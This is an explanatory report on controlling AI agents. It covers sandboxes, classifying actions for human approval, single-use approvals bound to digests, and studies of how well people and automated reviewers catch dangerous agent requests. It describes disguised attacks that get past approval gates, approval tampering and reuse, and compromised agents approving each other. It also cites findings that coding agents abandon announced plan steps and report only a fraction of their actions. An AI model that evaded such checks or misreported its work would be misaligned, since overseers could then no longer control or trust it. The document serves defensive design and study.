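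Each run should have its own writable storage, which the system deletes when the run ends. Runs can share the starting image and reference files as long as no run can change them. If they need a cache, a separate trusted program should fill it. *Sandlock* also aims to let an operator capture and preview a run's file changes, then keep or discard them. Useful notes from earlier invoices would have to go through a checked store that records their origin, which is less convenient than an ordinary folder.

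Some files cause harm only when a trusted program opens them later. Claude Code used to read a project's settings file at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Such a file can contain commands, so an untrusted project could run code before the user agreed. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed Claude Code to ignore project settings until the user trusts the folder.

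The accounts agent could cause similar trouble with a spreadsheet of the day's payments. The agent writes the file inside its sandbox, but a clerk opens it on her own computer, where formulas or macros in the spreadsheet may run. A safer design would have the agent return plain values, such as a supplier number and an amount, to a program outside the sandbox that checks them and builds the spreadsheet.

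People can limit what an agent is allowed to do in the real folders they share with it. Claude Cowork offers read-only access, read and write access, and read and write access without deletion. The software has to find a file's real location before checking permissions, because a link in a permitted folder may point to a file outside it.

### Fewer approval requests, more configuration

Claude Code asks permission before most commands unless it runs in a sandbox, where it can run commands freely and asks only when it needs something outside. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use.

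Anthropic gave no sample size, period or counting method, and its staff may not be typical users. The May 2026 account repeats the figure without describing a new measurement. Neither account says whether people examine the remaining requests more carefully, or how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. A large reduction is still easy to believe, because much of programming is editing files and running tests in one folder.

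The accounts agent would benefit much less from isolation. Its important actions are payments, which have effects outside any sandbox, so they still need approval however well the agent is isolated. The same is true of the ten daily requests to change bank details.

Sandboxing reduces approval requests but requires more configuration. Anthropic calls it "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs its own settings and anything that requires the network or the host weakens the isolation. Anthropic's documentation for Linux lists two packages the sandbox needs and an optional filter that blocks certain connections between programs on the same machine. A user who installs only the required packages leaves those connections open.

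Badly chosen settings can also bring back the approval problem. Claude Code has a program outside the sandbox that can let a command run without restrictions, so a tired user may approve an exception that removes the sandbox's protection. The original version of Cowork had no component that could grant such exceptions. Anthropic reasoned that office workers shouldn't have to judge commands they can't read, and the same applies to a clerk who handles invoices.

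The burden depends mostly on how often the work changes. A programmer who tries new packages and services every day will keep needing new settings. The accounts agent needs only its three destinations, so the company can set the boundary once and rarely change it.

### A check an assessor can run

Willison (2026) complains that sandbox makers rarely document their products thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust a given sandbox. An assessor can find out in part by running a small test program inside it. Asking the agent to break the rules is a poor substitute, because the model may decline and leave the boundary untested.

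| What the test program tries | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Contact a harmless test server that is not on the allow list | The proxy refuses and logs the destination |
| Open a marked test file elsewhere on the host | The attempt fails and appears in the log |
| Find a marked file that a different run has saved | The attempt fails and appears in the log |
| Read a dummy key from the credential store | The attempt fails and appears in the log, and the sandbox contains only placeholders |

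The assessor should also make one permitted request, such as reading the right contract. If that request fails too, the network may be broken, and the refusals are little evidence that the isolation works.

Checking the log entries is as important as checking the refusals. A virtual machine can pass the file tests without leaving any record, because the host's files don't exist inside it and the failed attempt never reaches the host. To record these attempts, the company needs a logging program inside the sandbox that immediately sends its entries to another machine. Code that takes over the sandbox could disable that program, so the proxy's log is more reliable.

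Two more tests cover the failures at Anthropic and Salesforce. The test program can try to contact a permitted service using a test account that doesn't belong to the company, and the proxy should refuse the request. The assessor can then look up who currently owns each domain on the allow list. The company should repeat all the tests whenever it changes the list, the starting image or the sandbox software, and repeat the ownership check about once a month even if it has made no changes.

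## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

A sandbox can't undo actions that take effect outside it, such as a bank transfer, so someone has to decide in advance which actions an agent may take on its own and which need a person's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when approval is needed. This is sensible because an agent following a planted instruction probably wouldn't ask for approval.

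### Four questions and four classes

The designer lists every kind of tool call the agent can make and asks four questions about each.

1. How much harm could it do? The designer should consider the worst version that the enforced limits allow, which may be much worse than the usual one.
2. Can anyone undo it, and how soon? The company can cancel a queued payment until the evening's transfers. After that it needs help from the recipient's bank. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a contract price.
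3. Does it affect people or systems outside the task? A draft e-mail affects nobody until someone sends it, but a new bank account affects the supplier and every later payment.
4. Did the user clearly ask for it? "Pay invoice 1182 at the contract price" names an action and a target, while "sort out the printing firm" leaves the agent to guess. An instruction in a supplier's e-mail doesn't count, because the supplier is not the user.

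The answers put each action into one of four classes:

```
if the job never needs the action,
   or one mistaken approval would do unacceptable harm:
    NEVER ALLOW

otherwise, if the harm is serious and nobody can undo it in time,
   or the action affects outsiders in a way they don't expect,
   or it changes something the user didn't clearly ask to change:
    ASK A PERSON

otherwise, if the action changes anything:
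    ALLOW AND LOG

otherwise:
    ALLOW
```

The payment system already records every request. For actions in the "allow and log" class, the entry also needs to include the old and new values so that someone can review a sample and reverse mistakes.

The accounts agent has a standing instruction to pay each supplier the contract price at the account on file. Its actions might fall into these classes:

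| Action | Main reason | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Read the contract for this invoice | It changes nothing, and the task's permissions cover only one supplier | Allow |
| Prepare a payment within the contract price, to the account on file | The supplier expects it, and the company can cancel it until the evening | Allow and log |
| Prepare a payment above the contract price | The standing instruction doesn't cover it | Ask a person |
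| Change a supplier's bank details | Money sent to a thief may never come back | Ask a person |
| Change a supplier's phone number | A clerk may use that number to verify new bank details | Ask a person |
| Raise its own spending limit or edit the logs | The job never needs it | Never allow |

Changing the phone number is riskier than it looks because the clerk uses that number for the verification call. An attacker who changed it first would receive the call.

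The agent has no permission to make the supplier register changes that need approval. It can only propose them, and a separate program makes each change once a clerk approves it. Routine payments don't need a person's approval. Meta's Rule of Two permits this if another reliable check replaces the person, and here the payment system checks the account and the contract price.

Fixed rules should block actions in the "never allow" class. In Anthropic's Claude Code, rules that deny an action apply in every mode, including one that skips permission prompts. A restriction that the user only states in conversation is weaker, because the software may drop that message when it condenses a long conversation. The cyber agencies would let a person approve a request to delete logs, and some systems need old logs deleted, but an agent that pays invoices has no need to delete logs, so a fixed rule can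 block it from doing so.

### How far 50 minutes goes

Suppose a clerk has 50 minutes a day to review the agent's requests. If she reviews all 200 invoices, she has 15 seconds for each, enough to read the supplier's name and the amount. If she reviews only the 10 changes of bank details, she has five minutes for each, enough to call the supplier on the number already on file and read back the new account number.

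The drawback is that nobody looks at the other 190 invoices before they are due, and they total about $950,000 a day. But a clerk with 15 seconds per invoice probably wouldn't catch the false ones that the payment limits let through, because she would have to find out whether the goods had arrived. She could instead spend four minutes on each bank change and use the remaining 10 minutes to properly check two routine invoices chosen at random.

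Every new kind of request takes time from the same 50 minutes. If 15 payments a day exceed the contract price, the clerk has 25 requests and two minutes for each, which may be too short for a phone call. An attacker could also send 90 false requests for new bank details, and she would then have 30 seconds for each of 100 requests. The company should limit how many requests she sees in a day and make the rest wait. Some honest suppliers would wait too, but a delay does less harm than a rushed approval. A sudden rise in requests should also set off an alarm.

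### What an approval request should contain

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compares an approval to the second factor in a login, such as a one-time code. The code adds protection only if a thief who has the password can't also get the code. Similarly, an approval helps only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. The paper cites a survey in which 15 of 21 agent systems in commercial use relied on some form of approval while running, and argues that most such approvals fail one of the two conditions.

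Anyone who can write in the agent's chat can answer a prompt such as "reply yes to continue". An approval prompt on the approver's phone is harder to reach, but if the agent writes the text, the approver sees a description that may not match the action. A one-time code shows that somebody typed the code, but not what they meant to approve.

A better request for the printing firm's change of bank details would look like this:

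```
Action:   replace the bank account on file
Supplier: printing firm, number 0417
Old:      account 20447193, used since March 2021
New:      account 61880352, at a different bank
Effect:   tonight's $5,000 and all later payments go to the new account
Source:   e-mail received today at 09:12, sender not verified
Undo:     staff can restore the old account at any time,
          but may not recover money already sent
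Check:    call the number on file, last changed in 2023
Expires:  today at 16:00
```

The supplier register and the payment system fill in these lines, and the mail server supplies the time of the e-mail. The agent supplies only the proposed account number. If the company also wants to show the agent's explanation, the screen should label it as the agent's claim and keep it separate from the facts.

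The "Check" line matters most because it gives the clerk a way to verify the request without relying on the agent or the e-mail. The request also separates undoing the record from recovering the money, because a button marked "reversible" would seriously mislead the clerk about the payment, even though the register entry can be undone.

### Tying the approval to what runs

Even a perfect request gives little protection if the agent can change the action after the clerk has approved it. The company can prevent this with a digest, a short code computed from a piece of data. In practice, any change to the data produces a different digest.

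1. The register program saves the proposed change in a fixed form, outside the agent's reach, and computes its digest.
2. The approval screen shows the clerk the saved change.
3. When she approves it, the approval service signs a record containing the digest, her name, an expiry time and a number that can be used once.
4. Just before making the change, the register program computes the digest again. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has used the number before.
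5. If everything matches, it marks the approval as used and then changes the account.

The program also repeats the ordinary policy checks at this point.

If the system marks the approval as used before the action runs, a crash can't leave it available for a second attempt. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, follows the same rule, so an approval is used up even if the tool fails. The clerk then has to approve the action again, which is annoying but safer, because a payment that appears to have failed may have gone through.

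Microsoft has taken a similar approach. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) cites the company's decision of 13 September 2026 to use an "action-bound, fail-closed approval protocol" in its toolkit for governing agents. "Fail-closed" means the system refuses the action if something goes wrong with the approval.

### A test of single-use approvals

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested approvals of this kind as part of a larger system. Separation of duties is an old accounting principle that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. In Jing's system, a planner proposes actions, and a policy gate allows them, refuses them or refers them to a person. An executor carries out the permitted actions, and an auditor reviews the records later. Each approval covers the exact bytes that will run and works only once.

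The September 2026 study used 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attacks disguised to get past the rules, 31 attempts to tamper with or reuse approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system on one Windows computer. The table shows results for four of them on the 117 disguised attacks that could run.

| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded |
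|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% |
| A gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% |
| Full system without a sandbox | 30.8% |
| Full system with a sandbox | 7.7% |

Checking the exact bytes before execution didn't change these figures, because the disguised attacks didn't alter anything after approval. It did raise the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Jing had first tied approvals only to an action's description, and in two of seven tests an altered file ran and deleted a decoy. Another early version sometimes let an agent reuse an approval, blocking only 77.8% of such attempts. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%.

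Jing's tests included no human approvers. The main figures assume that the agent approves its own request whenever the gate requires a person's approval, so they resemble the results for a company whose approver accepts every request. A careful approver might do better. However, the sandbox can also prompt a person to grant wider access, and Jing did not measure how often people would wrongly grant it.

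The 7.7% also comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran attacks in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result succeeded (7.6%). But none of these five were among the attacks the model predicted would succeed, so the agreement between the two percentages is partly luck.

The full system completed 48 of the 54 ordinary tasks and refused the other six, or 11.1%. The original count was 11 refusals, but Jing removed five after finding that the model had treated reading a file as writing to it. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. Jing traces the remaining refusals to a mismatch between the folders the gate allowed and those the sandbox allowed, so better configuration might prevent some. At 11.1%, the accounts agent would fail on about 22 invoices a day, though its tasks are very different.

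Jing also tried telling a model to seek approval before any dangerous action. Three commercial models each judged 150 cases five times, at the setting that should minimise randomness. Even so, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. The gate is an ordinary program, so this variation doesn't affect it.

The models let through 89.8% to 100% of the disguised attacks, but Jing's count includes cases where the model asked for approval. The experiment is good evidence that a model's decisions about approval are unstable, but weaker evidence of how often a model would have gone ahead without asking.

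In the tests, the log also lost almost 10% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31% when eight did. Jing fixed this by letting only one program write at a time. A company that relies on "allow and log" should test for the same fault, especially if its agent handles several invoices at once.

### Approving actions, plans or spending limits

Approving actions one at a time is the most precise method but takes the most time. The company can also approve a whole plan, set a spending limit in advance, or require two people to agree.

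| What people approve | Time needed for the accounts agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each change of bank details | 50 minutes a day | A caller or a false document deceives the clerk |
| A plan for handling invoices | One long review, repeated when the plan changes | Wrong data passes through the approved steps |
| A spending limit | A review when the limit changes | The company loses money up to the limit |
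| Each change of bank details, by two people | 100 minutes a day | Both people rely on the same false information |

A person can approve many actions at once by approving a plan, but the approval means little unless software holds the agent to the plan. Systems such as CaMeL do this by running the plan as code. Claude Code's plan mode holds the agent to the plan less strictly. According to Anthropic, Claude normally investigates, writes a plan and waits for the user's approval before editing the source files. The user can then review each edit or let another model judge the individual actions, in which case the user has approved only the general direction.

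Spending limits suit the 190 routine invoices, which are frequent and similar and carry only a small possible loss. A limit would be a poor substitute for approving a change of bank details, because a wrong change does damage with every later payment. The two methods can also work together. *Agenra* checks quotas and approvals separately, so a task that may send one message can't send two even if a person has approved both.

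Two-person approval doubles the work. If the two clerks have only 50 minutes between them, each can spend two and a half minutes on a request. Requiring a second person only for the largest suppliers might use their time better. If two of the ten daily changes qualify, this adds 10 minutes of work a day.

The benefit depends on how independently the two people work. If the second clerk sees that the first has already approved a change, she may assume somebody made the phone call. The system could hide the first decision until she has made her own, and ask her to check a different source, such as the bank details in the signed contract.

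A second agent's approval is not equivalent to a second person's. According to an industry analysis by Kovrr, which Jing quotes, a person cannot approve their own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". A hijacked accounts agent could do this if another agent approved whatever it proposed.

### Who may approve, and for how long

An approver should have the authority to take the action herself and shouldn't be the person who requested it. For example, a clerk who is allowed to edit the supplier register could approve the printing firm's new bank account, but the marketing employee who forwarded the firm's e-mail could not. The clerk should log in to the approval screen with credentials that the agent can't access.

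The cyber agencies want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly. The company should therefore record who approved each change and who set the clerk's workload. It would be unfair to blame her alone for a decision the company gave her 15 seconds to make.

Some systems accept approvals in ordinary language, which are easy to give but can be vague. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a separate model reviews actions, Anthropic requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't allow the agent to overwrite a software project's shared history, because the user hasn't named the branch. An approval normally covers one action, but the user can make it a standing permission. The reviewing model still has to interpret the user's words, so this method is less exact than a digest.

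A request and an approval need separate expiry times. A request for a new bank account can wait until the end of the working day. Once a clerk approves it, the software needs only a few minutes to make the change, so the approval can expire after 10 minutes. The short expiry time leaves less time for circumstances to change or for someone to misuse the approval.

If nobody answers an approval request, the system should refuse the action. Otherwise, an attacker could send a request when nobody is available to answer and wait for it to go through. Jing's gate refuses after a fixed time and records that no person made the decision. When Claude Code runs unattended, it also denies calls that need approval, unless the operator has set up a rule or a program that can approve them.

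If nobody answers a request to approve a change to a supplier's bank details, the company can leave the register unchanged and hold the supplier's payment until a clerk has called. An honest supplier is then paid a day late. In other jobs, doing nothing can cause harm. For example, an agent that maintains a hospital's computers may find a server failing at night, so the hospital would need somebody on call or a safe temporary measure chosen in advance.

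### What the cyber agencies and the EU require

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set out a graded scheme. Moderate-stakes actions need agreement among several agents, and high-stakes actions also need a person's approval. The agencies say that a person should approve actions where errors would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records.

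The moderate level is the weakest part of this scheme. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake, and the agencies warn that a compromised agent can exploit trust and consensus among agents. For a moderate-stakes action such as a $9,000 payment, a fixed check against the contract is probably better than a second agent's review. In the network traffic example, a person could not approve every connection, but an organisation could approve each destination once and let a proxy enforce the list.

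The agencies' guidance is advice, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding. It applies only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't one, whereas a system that screens job applicants usually is. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, under which providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

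- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the article doesn't require a person to approve every action.

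The law requires two-person approval in one case, when a remote biometric identification system identifies someone, for example by their face. The organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can warn the clerk against trusting the agent too much, but her employer decides whether she has 15 seconds or five minutes for each approval.

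Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems in use before these dates will come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

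## How well people review agents' requests

Human approval protects a company only if reviewers refuse harmful requests, such as a fraudulent change of bank details. Several recent experiments measured how often people catch an agent's dangerous or mistaken actions, and in most of them people did poorly.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they approved or refused Claude Code's requests in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

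People refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that judges each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often people and the automated reviewer disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated from these results by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
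|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of the 116 it wrongly allowed, so the two probably share some weaknesses.

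Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated reviewer's refusal rate didn't change. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to run each test, and testers who got through 50 requests may have clicked through them faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

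Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it published the result while making that product the default. Its account omits the commands and how often either side refused harmless requests in this experiment. The missing refusal rates are a serious gap, because a reviewer that blocks everything would score 100%.

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they were not using their own code and nothing they valued was at risk. Some may have reasoned, sensibly, that a destructive command does no harm in a disposable test environment. The sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two points either way, but the figure is still a poor estimate of how often engineers would refuse to delete their employer's database.

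The gap between the testers and the automated reviewer is so wide that the main conclusion still holds. Even if people refused four times as often on their own systems, they would catch only 54%. Asking people to approve a long series of routine commands is therefore a weak defence, and it very likely gets weaker as the session goes on.

The experiment didn't test whether an automated reviewer is better than people carefully reviewing a few serious requests. The testers each saw one kind of dangerous request, a command, among many ordinary ones. The accounts clerk, by contrast, has five minutes and a phone number to check each change of bank details. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

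### What approval rates can and can't show

According to Anthropic's August figure, Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests. The March figure was 93%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, so the rise is not good evidence that users became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose that one in 200 requests for new bank details is fraudulent. A clerk who refuses only the fraudulent requests approves 99.5% of the total, but so does a clerk who refuses one in 200 at random and almost never catches a fraud. The company can't tell them apart unless it knows which requests should have been refused. Most of Claude Code's requests are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

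Other evidence also suggests that many users don't read agents' requests. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites responses from Perplexity and Anthropic that both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

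Users also configure agents to skip approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

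*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

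Some of this is a change of method rather than carelessness. The newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching and interrupting works reasonably well when the user can undo a bad edit, but it would be a bad way to supervise bank transfers, which are hard to reverse.

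Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This shows that people will read a request and push back when it concerns something they care about. But it isn't evidence that they are good at finding danger, since a user may reject a plan simply because she wanted a different feature.

### Independent studies of people supervising agents

Automation bias affects people who are trying to be careful as well as those who click without reading. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete small tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code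 at four or five out of five.

Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some professional developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct.

People without a technical background did somewhat better on everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

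Their caution depended heavily on the action, which an average would hide. Of the 34 people in this group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport without being asked, 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The actions were mild, so a person who approved $12 of travel insurance may simply have wanted it.

Supervision sometimes clearly helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied websites designed to manipulate visitors. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. However, they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

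### Older evidence from hospitals and web browsers

Hospitals had the problem of too many alerts long before AI agents. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software may warn of an allergy or a dangerous combination. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. As with approval rates, these figures don't show how many overrides were mistakes, because a doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years.

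The evidence from browser warnings is more hopeful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only 33% of Firefox's. They clicked through roughly a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. The design of the warnings may explain part of the gap between the browsers. Repetition may also contribute, because Firefox could save an exception and not show the warning again.

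### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require it and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The requirement still makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency can adopt one it should have rejected. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who was supposed to catch it rather than on whoever chose the system.

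Green wants institutions, before adopting the algorithm, to justify using it at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He doesn't propose simply removing the person.

The argument applies to the accounts agent. Suppose a manager gives the agent unrestricted access to payments and tells the auditors that a clerk approves every payment, but the clerk has only 15 seconds for each invoice. Without her, the auditors might have insisted on payment limits. If so, her approval has made the company less safe, and she will be on record as having approved any fraudulent invoice she misses.

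*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the related argument that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. It asks developers to design around the limits of human attention, including when they decide which actions need a person's consent and how often to ask for it. Many designers respond similarly to objections like Green's. They argue that people fail because they receive too many bad requests, and that sending them a few good ones instead would make their judgement useful again.

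### Would fewer and better requests help?

Sending reviewers fewer requests may make agents safer, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In the simulations in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), sending every risky action to a tiring reviewer could be less safe than sending fewer. But simulations can't show how quickly real people tire. Anthropic's testers did refuse more often early in a session, but even then only 17% of the time.

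In Yan's study, people who received fewer requests did not block a larger share of the unwanted actions. A second group saw only the requests that a model had picked out, which included all seven unwanted actions. They received 10 requests instead of 18 and blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who saw every request. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and received about 11 requests, but blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the assistant to ask, and they then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions it asked about. Yan assigned some of this group without randomising. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer requests over a full working day.

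The evidence for better requests is stronger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested the effect of showing reviewers more information. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

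| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

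Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The benefit of the last step is uncertain, because the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best version, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers who rarely see unsafe requests may do worse than these volunteers, for whom half the requests were unsafe.

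Stronger warnings also helped somewhat in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), but even with the strongest one, three-quarters of people noticed nothing wrong. The study's 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated, for example to favour one job applicant. With a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed something wrong. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these percentages may not be exact.

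A clearer display can also give false reassurance. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people try an improved view of an agent's work. The participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These are rough estimates with so few people, but they fit the misplaced confidence of the programmers in Dissanayake's study.

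Agents often depart from the plans they present, so plans may be a weaker kind of request to review than their high rejection rate suggests. Coding agents in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) dropped about a quarter of the steps they had announced, and their final reports mentioned only about 9% of their actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of one action. The clerk could approve "update the supplier's record" without seeing the wrong account number. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), people edited an agent's plan before it ran, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues summarise the finding as that involvement in planning doesn't produce appropriate trust.

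So the reply to Green is about half right. Better information can cut the share of unsafe approvals by half or more, but it doesn't make human approval reliable enough to be the only protection against a serious loss. A more convincing approval screen could also make a bad system easier to justify. The reviewers in Yan's and Hossain's studies could judge only what the screen showed them, whereas the accounts clerk can phone the supplier. Phoning should work much better, but these studies didn't measure it. The company would have to test that itself, which is close to what Green asks of governments.

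### Measuring a company's own approvers

The most direct way to measure how well people review agents' requests is to plant harmless test requests among the real ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for experiments that measure people's comprehension, the quality of their approvals, the errors they detect and their fatigue. A company can collect much of this data from its approval screen.

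| Measure | How to collect it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of planted bad requests | Add one test a day at a random time | Clerks may learn to recognise the tests |
| Refusals of honest requests | Check later with the suppliers concerned | A clerk who refuses everything passes every planted test |
| Time per decision | Record when the request opens and when the clerk decides | An open window may mean a coffee break |
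| Refusals by risk class | Plant tests in each class that needs approval | Each class will have only a few tests |
| Change over a shift | Compare tests from the first and last hours | Harder requests may arrive at certain times |

For the accounts clerk, a planted test could be a request to change the bank details of a dummy supplier. The request should look like any other, and the register program should discard it whatever she decides. The phone number on file should reach a colleague who denies having asked for the change. Calling that number is her best protection, and a test that left out the call would measure only how well she reads the screen.

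One test a day raises her load from 10 requests to 11 and leaves about four and a half minutes for each. Suppose she has refused 16 of 20 tests after 20 working days. That is 80%, but with so few tests her true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If she has refused 80 of 100 after five months, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. The result may still overstate how well she catches real fraud, because fraud is normally much rarer than one request in 11.

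Review time is useful mainly for finding approvals that were too quick to be careful. If a clerk approves a change after 20 seconds, she almost certainly didn't make the call. In Dissanayake's study, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing it. Asking clerks how sure they feel is much less informative than timing their reviews.

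If the company tells the clerk about a missed test immediately, she will probably be unusually alert for the next request, which could distort the measurement. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. Giving feedback at the end of the week avoids this problem and may also help her improve. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

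The company should tell staff that it runs tests, and set an acceptable refusal rate before it sees the results. If clerks refuse too few of the test requests, it can give them fewer requests or a better screen and test again. It can also limit the loss from a wrong approval, for example by holding the first payment to any new account for a week so that the real supplier has time to complain.

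## Using an automated reviewer in place of a person

Anthropic and OpenAI have handed most approval decisions in their programming agents to an automated reviewer. A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it sees only part of the situation and can't, for example, phone a supplier.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. In one example adapted from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on a shared server and tried to delete the ones that seemed to match. In auto mode, an action like this goes through up to four steps.

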